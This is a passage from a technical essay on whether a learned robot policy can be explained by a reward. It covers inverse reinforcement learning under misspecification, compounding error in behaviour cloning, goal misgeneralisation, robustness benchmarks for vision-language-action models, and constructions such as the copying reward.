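Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behaviour model robust to an error if the observer still infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the optimality model, which assumes the robot acts optimally, is not robust to any error. This is because, leaving ties aside, if a robot's behaviour is not optimal for its true reward, an observer who assumes optimality will infer a reward for which that behaviour is optimal, and that reward must have different optimal policies from the true one.

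The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The observer recovers the right optimal policies as long as the robot takes the best action more often than any other in every state. To rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the observer can be wrong only about the noise level. In the two-merge example, no positive weights meet even the first, weaker condition, because whatever the weights, the car reliably makes the worse choice in at least one merge. Allowing for noise protects an observer when a robot slips now and then, but not when it makes the same mistake every time, as a network that always picks its highest-scoring action will.

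Two things limit how far these theorems apply to passengers. Skalse and Abate exclude behaviour that is impossible under the observer's model, and the two-merge car's behaviour is impossible under the model of a passenger who assumes optimality and sensible weights. They also assume that a true reward exists, but a policy from imitation learning has none. Even when a true reward exists, a passenger doesn't need it. If some other reward makes the car's actual driving optimal, the passenger can predict that driving better with it than with the true reward, at least until the situation changes.

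The 2022 paper counted an inferred reward as either right or wrong, and assumed that an observer who was nearly right about the discount factor or the transition probabilities would infer a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between rewards and found that this is not guaranteed. Their measure runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more, which they consider very large. They also prove that for any behaviour model in which policies vary continuously with rewards, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very different reward.

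For example, a Boltzmann driver with *a* = *b* = 0.001 and another with *a* = *b* = −0.001 both drive almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical, but their rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite order. When the noise level is left free, the best fit to the two merges is random action, where the inferred reward is least stable.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a passenger who considers only a couple of sensible weights may do much better. In the original lane change, a passenger who believed that the other driver yields four times out of five, instead of three out of four, would make only a small error, putting the lower bound on *c* at about 0.92 instead of 0.8. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is in the restricted set. For a learned policy, it is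 uncertain whether the set contains the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a worst case in which a tiny error in the behaviour model leads to a huge error in the inferred weights, but it requires a demonstrator who is biased at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that if the policies are strongly log-concave in the weights, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the average gap between the assumed and the actual behaviour. Roughly, this condition means that if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it does not become attractive again as the weight rises further. They give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

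Some of their experiments resemble the case of a learned robot. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they inferred the pad's location from the behaviour of networks that were only partly trained. The error stayed small when the network behaved much like a near-optimal one. They also used behaviour cloning to train a network to imitate landings by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to this network's behaviour, the inferred location became more accurate, without sudden jumps.

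Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. They also object that two sets of weights can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite order. Both objections are sound in general, though they have less force when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. The experiments are good evidence that a simple objective can be inferred correctly from a slightly imperfect policy, but they don't address a policy that is far from optimal for every simple objective.

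A more recent result has the same limit. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task so that the inferred reward carries over to others. If the expert falls short of the behaviour they assume, their guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to the shortfall. That error is small when the shortfall is small, but in the two-merge example with *a* = 1, the car forgoes everything it could have gained in merge B, even under the most favourable weight, *b* = 2.

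Good average performance is not enough either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act optimally. Even if the agent is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, the observer cannot, in general, recover all of its preferences, because its behaviour need not reveal how it ranks the actions it avoids. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can bound the error in the inferred reward according to how often the agent visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the exact value of every action, and an agent that is still learning does not know these values.

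Knowing what kind of mistakes a robot makes can matter more than how much it errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know what kind of irrationality an agent has with observers who assume Boltzmann rationality by default. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving environment. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a better one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the better one. Engineers who knew that their robot planned only four steps ahead could tell people so when they explained its objective, but a trained network's mistakes can seldom be described so simply.

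People can also read too much into a robot's behaviour by treating it as a lesson. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied the reverse case, in which a robot learns from a person who may be teaching or just doing the task. They proved that a robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught does worse than one that wrongly assumes it is not, and data from 60 people supported this. If someone walks on the pavement, a robot that expects a lesson concludes that the grass is forbidden, but the person may have had no preference. Passengers who have just watched a set of teaching examples could make the same mistake if they interpret ordinary driving as more teaching.

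### Why the training reward misleads

Engineers who trained a car by reinforcement learning could tell people the reward they used. Suppose they trained the two-merge car with *a* = 1 and *b* = 7, and tell a safety driver that it is cautious. The optimal choice under that reward is to fall in behind in both merges, and the driver expects the car to do so. It does in merge B, but in merge A it cuts in.

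The same problem arises with other numbers. Leaving ties aside, someone who knows the training reward and reasons perfectly will predict the optimal action in every situation, so they will mispredict the policy exactly where it errs. Allowing for noise barely helps, because a Boltzmann observer considers a mistake less likely the more reward it loses. With *T* = 1, the driver would put the chance of the car going ahead in merge A at about 1 in 22,000. A safety driver is there to catch such mistakes, but the announcement gives them a reason not to watch for this one.

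Teaching by example has the same flaw if the examples are computed from the training reward. The algorithm would compute the optimal trajectory for *b* = 7 and show the car falling in behind in merge A, which the real car never does. Engineers could show recordings of the real car instead, but then passengers would see the contradiction between merges A and B.

The driving studies and grid-game experiments would not expose the problem, because they scored people's predictions against optimal behaviour. A driver who expected the car to fall in behind in merge A would be scored as correct. None of these experiments used a robot that departs from its stated reward, so the case for over-trust rests on this argument. The experiments did not measure how strongly real drivers would be affected.

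Knowing the training reward can still help a driver. If the policy rarely errs, a driver who knows the reward will usually predict the car's behaviour correctly. The driver can also use the reward to judge what the car ought to do, and so can recognise a mistake and brake when a supposedly cautious car starts to pull ahead in merge A. This requires the driver to treat the reward as a standard for the car's behaviour without relying on it as a forecast. Even then, the driver can't tell from the reward where mistakes will occur.

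## Why do imitation learning and deep reinforcement learning produce such policies?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning produce policies that depart from a sensible objective in different places and for different reasons. The reason affects whether telling people about an objective can still help them understand the policy.

### Copying several people at once

Behaviour cloning scores a network only on how well it matches the recorded actions, regardless of what those actions achieved. Most VLAs are scored the same way, though their methods of producing actions vary. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that divide the range of each motor command into bins and predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next word, and others that turn random noise into a stretch of smooth motion.

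Even a policy that copies its demonstrator perfectly is only as consistent as that demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves limits on how far a cloned policy's return can fall below the demonstrator's, where the demonstrator may follow any policy, optimal or not.

Suppose engineers record two drivers, each consistent in their choices. Both have *a* = 1. The hurried driver has *b* = 1 and goes ahead in both merge A and merge B, while the cautious driver has *b* = 8 and falls in behind in both. The hurried driver mostly drives on the motorway, where merge A is common, and the cautious driver mostly drives in town, where merge B is common. If each supplies 80% of the recordings of their usual merge, the best-fitting network gives going ahead a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. A car that always takes the more probable action then goes ahead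 in A and falls in behind in B. This policy isn't optimal for either driver's weights or, by the earlier arithmetic, for any other sensible weights.

Balancing the recordings would not fix this. With equal shares from each driver, the network chooses each option with equal probability in both merges. That is optimal only where the two options are equally good, and they can be equally good in both merges only if the reward is zero. A network that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error does worse, because its best answer is the average of the two drivers' angles, which may point the car at the side of the other vehicle. If each recording had a label identifying its driver, the network could keep the two styles apart.

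### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A clone also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it picks the wrong action once in 1,000 decisions in situations the demonstrator met, and a drive takes 100 decisions. If a mistake didn't affect later decisions, the car would average 0.1 mistakes per drive. But one wrong turn of the wheel can put the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the network had no examples to learn from. If it then gets every later decision wrong, the average rises to about 5, an effect called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If the clone's error rate is ε on the demonstrator's states and the penalty is at most 1 per step, then over *T* steps the clone's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by up to *T*²ε.

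They also ran the experiment in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a clone of a human player kept falling off however many laps they added to its training, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that nearly maximised its objective and always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, which no trade-off between speed and danger can explain. Someone who had watched only the stretches where Mario ran smoothly would have inferred a reasonable objective and mispredicted what he would do at every obstacle where he got stuck.

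Their remedy, DAgger, has the learner act and the expert give the right action for each state the learner reached, then retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. These experiments used simple linear controllers. DAgger also needs an expert available during training, which few robot projects can provide for long.

Theorists are still working out how badly errors must compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that this result depends on allowing a separate rule for every time step. If one network serves all time steps and can represent a deterministic demonstrator exactly, the performance shortfall from ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to *T*.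 In their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, cloning did no worse on longer tasks once they had scaled the rewards to task length. However, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when demonstrators vary, as humans do.

Robots move continuously, which can make a clone's error grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential, even in systems that look benign, when the demonstrator and the clone both follow simple, smooth policies. Engineers can avoid this by collecting sufficiently varied demonstrations, and more elaborate kinds of policy can reduce it.

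### Misleading cues and missing information

Some mistakes come from a cue that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this causal confusion in 2019. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly from the light, without using the pedestrian ahead. Once the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. Testing the network on further recordings would not expose the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too. In Atari games, they found that cloned policies played worse when the screen displayed the demonstrator's previous action, although the policies had more information.

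The demonstrator may also have used information that the robot lacks. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, mention hand gestures at intersections, which human drivers understand and a self-driving car may not. Suppose the other driver waves the car through in 70% of otherwise identical merges, and the demonstrator goes ahead only after a wave. These merges all look the same to the car, so the best-fitting clone goes ahead 70% of the time, whether or not anyone waved. More recordings would only bring its rate closer to 70%. Under almost any reward, a car that cannot see waves would do best to make the same choice at all these merges, and a random mixture is optimal only if the choices are equally good. A passenger who can see the other driver may look for the trade-off that made the car go when nobody waved, and not find one.

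Missing abilities have a similar effect. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but lacks the sense of touch to insert it as a person would. A plan that is optimal for human fingers may not be optimal for the robot's gripper. They treat this part of the error as something better algorithms or more computing cannot reduce, though the robot can learn through practice which of the unavoidable mistakes are serious.

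### Falling short of a stated reward

Reinforcement learning does optimise a return, so its failures need other explanations. For the car that engineers trained with *a* = 1 and *b* = 7, for example, falling in behind is best in both merges.

The policy's network may be too small to distinguish merge A from a more common merge in which going ahead is right. It will then go ahead in both, and may still be the best network of its size. This is an unlikely explanation for the largest robot models. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) nearly tripled the part of its model that produces actions, from 35 million to 100 million parameters, but the model's score on a robustness test rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. That model learned by imitation, but the result suggests that data and inputs can matter more than size.

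Training may also stop too soon. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a VLA to pick up and place objects. The VLA took about 400,000 simulated steps to outperform the best imitation-trained version on unfamiliar objects and tables. Stopping earlier would have left a worse policy with the same stated reward.

Even long training can leave errors in rare situations, including errors that a safety driver needs to know about. The car loses 10 units of reward by going ahead in merge A, but if A is one merge in 10,000, the mistake lowers the average return by only 0.001 per merge. If the returns from single merges have a standard deviation of 5, someone comparing average returns would need about 25 million merges to reduce the random error in the average to 0.001.

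Engineers often change what the algorithm maximises, commonly by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. If the bonus has weight α, the best policy in a single choice follows the Boltzmann model, with Q-values as the scores and α as the noise scale. With α = 1, a perfectly trained car goes ahead in merge B 27% of the time, even though the stated reward favours falling in behind. A forgiving observer can allow for this variation, but in longer tasks the bonus can also change which action is most likely, because it favours states in which several actions are about equally good.

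Shaping terms are extra rewards for progress, and they can do more damage. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the following year that a shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is any score for states, *s* the present state and *s*′ the next. With such a term, the bicycle would have lost by turning back what it gained by approaching the goal. An observer could have predicted the circles from the shaped reward, but not from the goal alone.

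Current robot training also mixes objectives in another way. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains vision-language-action models by reinforcement learning in simulation, with an added imitation term that keeps their behaviour close to recordings from real robots. The resulting policy is a compromise between the reward and the recorded behaviour, so an explanation that gives only the reward leaves out part of what shaped the policy.

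### Learning a different goal

A policy can also be competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often without getting the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same return throughout training, so the reward did not favour either goal.

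Of these faults, this one does the least harm to objective communication. The agent is not optimal for the stated reward, but a reward that is easy to understand, reaching the right-hand end, predicts the agent's behaviour well. Someone still has to discover that reward, and examples from the training levels would not help, because both rewards predict the same behaviour there.

### What current robots do when the scene changes

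The game examples are old, and today's VLAs have far larger networks, pretrained on web images and text. Researchers mostly test whether VLAs still have these problems by using variations on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. A robot can therefore succeed more than 90% of the time by repeating memorised movements.

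*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one thing at a time. The table gives percentage success rates for three of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot starts in a different pose | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 90.4 | 76.5 |

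Most of the models still performed well with extra objects in the scene. Moving the target reduced success much more, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stands. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

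Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so some robots may have failed at a new task because they received the old instruction. In an independent re-evaluation, the success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when it received the right instruction. This result comes from an online discussion thread, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the test.

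They repeated the test with moved objects. π0.5 succeeded every time in the original layouts, about 60% of the time with the target 14 cm from its original position, and about 10% of the time at 28 cm. At 35 cm it never succeeded, even where the object was within reach.

A robot that maximised its chance of getting the bottle into the basket would reach for the bottle wherever it was, so these policies are not optimal for the instructed task. It is less clear whether some other simple reward fits them, because the tests recorded success and failure and did not try other rewards. A reward for moving the gripper to the usual place would explain why the robot grasps at empty air, but that place would differ for each task, and the reward would not explain why a changed camera angle can make the robot fail when no object has moved.

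The problem persists in recent models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty position sensors. Their success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The models also had different weaknesses. Even the mildest distracting text in the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and one other model with under 2% of their normal success, while the other five kept about 60% or more. π0.5 did best overall, but the strongest motion blur left it with 0.5% of its normal success. Learning when one robot fails therefore does little to help people predict when another will, even if both have nearly the same success rate on ordinary tasks.

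### Does reinforcement learning reduce the problem?

The study by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that it can. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available model, in two ways: by imitation, on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and by reinforcement learning, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. The two versions did about equally well under training conditions, but the reinforcement-learning version succeeded 42.6% more often on unfamiliar objects and tables. Its advantage was largest when the robot or the objects started in new positions, or when an object moved during the attempt. It had learned to recover from failed grasps, whereas the imitation version continued without correcting them, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no failures.

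This fits the idea that trial and error corrects compounding error, since the robot practises in the states its own mistakes lead to. Trial and error did not help with unfamiliar backgrounds and image noise, where the two versions performed about equally. The experiments covered only simulated picking and placing.

Results on LIBERO-Plus are less encouraging. RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to a model trained by imitation, yet in the table it performs almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT, and slightly worse under every change except lighting. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a modest gain for a robot planner, from 66.7% after supervised training to 72.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning fixed 1,547 failures but introduced 999 new ones, a net gain of 548 cases. Someone who had learned when to step in with the old version would now have to learn the new failures and stop expecting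 the ones that were fixed.

### Do more capable robots come closer to optimal?

Theory gives some support to the reply that these are faults of immature robots, and that better ones will come close enough to optimal for the differences not to matter. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, the clone's shortfall from its demonstrator falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, so a clone of one near-optimal demonstrator should become near-optimal with enough of them. This requires a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy, so the result does not cover the case of the unseen wave. It also does not cover pooled recordings from two drivers with different weights, because they provide no single near-optimal demonstrator to approach.

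Benchmark scores have risen. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists OpenVLA, from 2024, at 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus and the best earlier model from 2026 at 73.2%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model scoring 96.75% on the ordinary tasks scores 80% on the changed scenes without training on them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% when the robot starts in a different pose, the change that reduced π0 to 6.6%. Its method alone does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

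RageVLA shows most directly what has to change. Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 demonstrations with objects and furniture in random places, and gave the policy an explicit list of objects and their positions. With the target moved 28 cm in one direction, the policy succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for π0.5, but it succeeded only about half the time when the target moved in the other direction. When they gave it false positions but left the camera images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was heading for the detected positions of the objects. They tested only in simulation, and because they changed the data and the inputs together, they cannot say how much each contributed. Still, "reach for the bottle" describes this policy's behaviour far better than it would describe a memorised movement, and people could use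 that description to predict what the policy will do.

The reply is partly right, because more capable robots do come closer to optimal for the task they have been set. But that helps people less than it might seem to, because the reward for such a task usually counts only success. Unless discounting favours speed, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, however it gets there. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) found that during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a VLA's attempts became more alike overall, while its successful attempts became less alike. A person clearing the table beside such a robot may know that the bottle will end up in the basket, but not whether the arm will pass in front of them or behind the glasses.

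## Can a reward always be found that makes the policy optimal?

The faults described so far are departures from particular rewards, either the stated one or the ones people would think of. Mathematically, the robot is nearly always maximising some reward, as a defender of objective communication could point out, even if nobody has identified it. This is because in an ordinary MDP one can write down, in a line, a reward that makes a given policy optimal. However, that reward may not help a passenger understand the robot.

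### Rewards that fit any policy

A reward can always be found, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward. Any other constant reward has the same effect, provided the robot cannot end the task early. More data does not rule out these rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, using each to rule out the rewards under which that demonstrator would have done too badly. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, but a constant reward always remains because no demonstrator does badly under it.

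*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a reward that gives 1 whenever the robot does what its policy would do, and 0 otherwise. Call this the copying reward. For the two-merge car, it gives 1 for going ahead in merge A and 1 for falling in behind in merge B. Following the policy gets 1 at every step, the most any policy can get, and each deviation lowers the total. The copying reward therefore makes the car's policy the only optimal one, and it does the same for any deterministic policy. The reward for following the policy has to be the same in every state. If a robot got 1 for staying in one place and could get 100 for staying in another, it would do better to move.

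Writing down the copying reward requires already knowing what the policy does in every state. A passenger who learns its values for merges A and B learns only what the car does in those two merges. The reward also doesn't depend on consequences. If a worn brake meant that falling in behind in merge B ended in a collision, the copying reward for falling in behind would still be 1. A network that has finished training and doesn't detect the worn brake would still fall in behind, so the reward predicts its action correctly, but that prediction comes from knowing the policy rather than a goal.

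A policy that randomises has no single action to reward in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, deal with policies that give every action some probability, on the assumption that the robot also earns an entropy bonus of weight λ for varying its actions. Choose any function *V* that assigns a number to each state, and set

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)]

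where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and E averages over the next state *s*′. With this reward and the bonus together, the policy is optimal, and *V*(*s*) is the return it can expect from state *s*.

The cloned car goes ahead at 70% of merges because it cannot see the other driver's wave. For a single merge, with λ = 1 and *V* = 0, the reward is log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for going ahead and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for falling in behind.

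| Chance of going ahead | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.78 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 100% | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

Going ahead 70% of the time gives the highest total. The same recipe would have produced a reward for 40% or 99%.

Because *V* can be chosen freely, many rewards fit the policy equally well. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy determines only *n*(*k* − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other *n* are the values of *V*. Changing them moves reward between the present and the future, as the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell do. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the robot takes an action for its own sake or for where it leads.

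This construction also changes what "optimal" means, because it now includes being unpredictable for its own sake. That fits a robot trained with an entropy bonus, but the cloned car's actions vary only because the recorded driving did. The formula also contains the policy's own probabilities, so, like the copying reward, it restates the policy.

### Why a robot that randomises must be indifferent

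Without the bonus, randomising between actions is optimal only if their Q-values are equal, because a car that sometimes took the worse action could raise its return by always taking the better one.

Many networks give every action a probability above zero, and some robots choose actions by sampling from these probabilities. Such a robot is optimal only if all actions are equally good in every state. The reward must then have the form *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)], which is the formula of Cao and colleagues with λ set to zero. When these rewards are added up over time, the values of later states cancel in expectation, so every policy earns the same return from a given starting state, as it would under a zero reward. If the robot instead always takes its most probable action, its policy is deterministic and the copying reward again makes it optimal.

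### When the reward depends only on the state

Both the copying reward and the entropy formula assign rewards to actions. A passenger would rather hear about outcomes, such as where the car is heading and what it avoids. Explaining those requires a reward that depends only on the state, and a useful reward of that kind may not exist.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal, the set now called its feasible reward set. If the reward depends only on the state, the robot earns the same amount now whichever action it takes, so the present reward drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes, shows from the definition of optimality. What remains is that the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Komanduru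 and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(*P*(*s*) − *Pᵃ*(*s*)) (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0, for every state *s* and every other action *a*

*R* lists the reward for each state. *P* is the table of next-state probabilities when the robot follows its policy, and *P*(*s*) is the row for state *s*. *Pᵃ*(*s*) is the corresponding row if the robot takes action *a* instead. *I* is the identity matrix, and (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* is the expected return from each state.

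Consider a patrol robot with two posts, left and right. At each step it can stay or switch, and it always switches. The expected returns are

*V*(left) = *R*(left) + γ*V*(right)
*V*(right) = *R*(right) + γ*V*(left)

Subtracting one from the other gives *V*(left) − *V*(right) = (*R*(left) − *R*(right)) / (1 + γ), so the post with the higher reward also has the higher expected return. Switching is optimal at both posts only if each has an expected return at least as high as the other's, so their rewards must be equal. Staying put is then optimal too, so no reward on the robot's states predicts that it will switch, even though "it always switches" describes its behaviour completely.

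Every policy is optimal under some non-zero state reward. Komanduru and Honorio allow for exceptions, but by their own formula there are none, because both rows of probabilities sum to 1 and so a constant reward always satisfies the condition with equality. The more important question is whether some state reward makes a policy strictly better than the alternatives. For some policies, like the patrol robot's, every feasible state reward leaves a tie.

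Even with an entropy bonus, no state reward makes the patrol robot's policy optimal. Suppose the robot switches posts 90% of the time from either post, and λ = 1. For a state reward to fit, the logarithm of the odds of switching, log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, would have to equal γ(*V*(right) − *V*(left)) at the left post and γ(*V*(left) − *V*(right)) at the right post. The second expression is the negative of the first, so they can't both equal 2.2. A state reward exists only if the chances of switching from the two posts add up to 100%. For example, one exists for a robot that leaves the left post 90% of the time and the right post 10% of the time, and so spends most of its time at the right post. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a state reward exists only if a system of equations has a solution, and the system has one equation for every combination of state and action but only one unknown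 per state.

The feasible reward set is also hard to find for a robot with cameras. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate this set efficiently from data when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. They propose grading each reward by how close to optimal the behaviour is under it, instead of sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible.

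### Memory and partial observation

So far the policy has used only the present state, but some robot policies also use earlier observations. Suppose the patrol robot now switches at every second step. At each post it sometimes stays and sometimes switches, so a reward that depends only on the post and the action can make this policy optimal only if both actions are optimal at both posts. Every policy is then optimal. If the state also records whether the robot has just moved, the policy becomes deterministic and the copying reward makes it optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that putting the whole history into the state handles memory and partial observation in general. But with ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and the copying reward needs an entry for each.

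Partial observation can also make randomising strictly better than any fixed choice. Suppose a robot with no memory starts at either end of a corridor, with equal probability. A charger stands in the middle, one step from each end, and the two ends look identical to the robot's camera. If the robot always drives right, it reaches the charger from the left end but pushes against the wall for ever at the right end. If it tosses a coin at every step, it eventually reaches the charger from either end. With a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and γ = 0.9, tossing a coin earns 0.91 on average, and always driving the same way earns 0.5. The car that couldn't see the wave gained nothing by randomising because it chose only once per merge, whereas the corridor robot faces the same view and chooses again until it succeeds.

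This robot has a simple goal and pursues it as well as its camera allows. Someone who can see the whole corridor will still regard half of its moves at the ends as mistakes. To predict its moves, they need to know both the goal and what the robot cannot tell apart.

### Behaviour that no reward singles out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that for each kind, there are tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

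Suppose a hospital robot meets people in two corridors and can pass them on the left or the right. The designer doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors. Any Markov reward that makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal must make both sides optimal in each corridor. Any combination of optimal actions, one for each state, is an optimal policy, so passing on the left in one corridor and on the right in the other is also optimal. A Markov reward cannot make the best side in one corridor depend on the side chosen in the other. The paper gives a similar example, in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

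This is consistent with the copying reward, because that reward picks out one policy, whereas the hospital task requires picking out two and excluding the mixtures. In another of the paper's counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state the robot never reaches, so no reward can make one earn more than the other. This case, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also analyses, is less troubling because nobody needs to predict what the robot does in that state.

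The hospital example matters for explanation because the rule "it keeps to whichever side it started on" is easy to learn and useful for predicting the robot, but is not an objective in this sense. Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

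A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in reasonable time. However, Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem in which the reward can take only finitely many values is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. This is unfortunate because people would presumably find a reward with three levels, such as good, neutral and bad, easier to remember than one with a different number for every state.

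Their most important theorem for a passenger is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Cao and colleagues prove something similar about observed behaviour under an entropy bonus. If an agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in two environments, then either a single reward explains both policies and is unique apart from an added constant, or no reward explains both. One can construct a reward for the roads a passenger has already seen, but an objective is supposed to apply to other roads too.

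### Does simplicity pick out the real goal?

Requiring a simple goal and treating departures from it as errors might rule out the copying reward. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this idea for observers trying to work out what a person wants. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. They then asked whether a preference for simple pairs would identify the right one, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

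Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But one can build several absurd pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy;
- the copying reward, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
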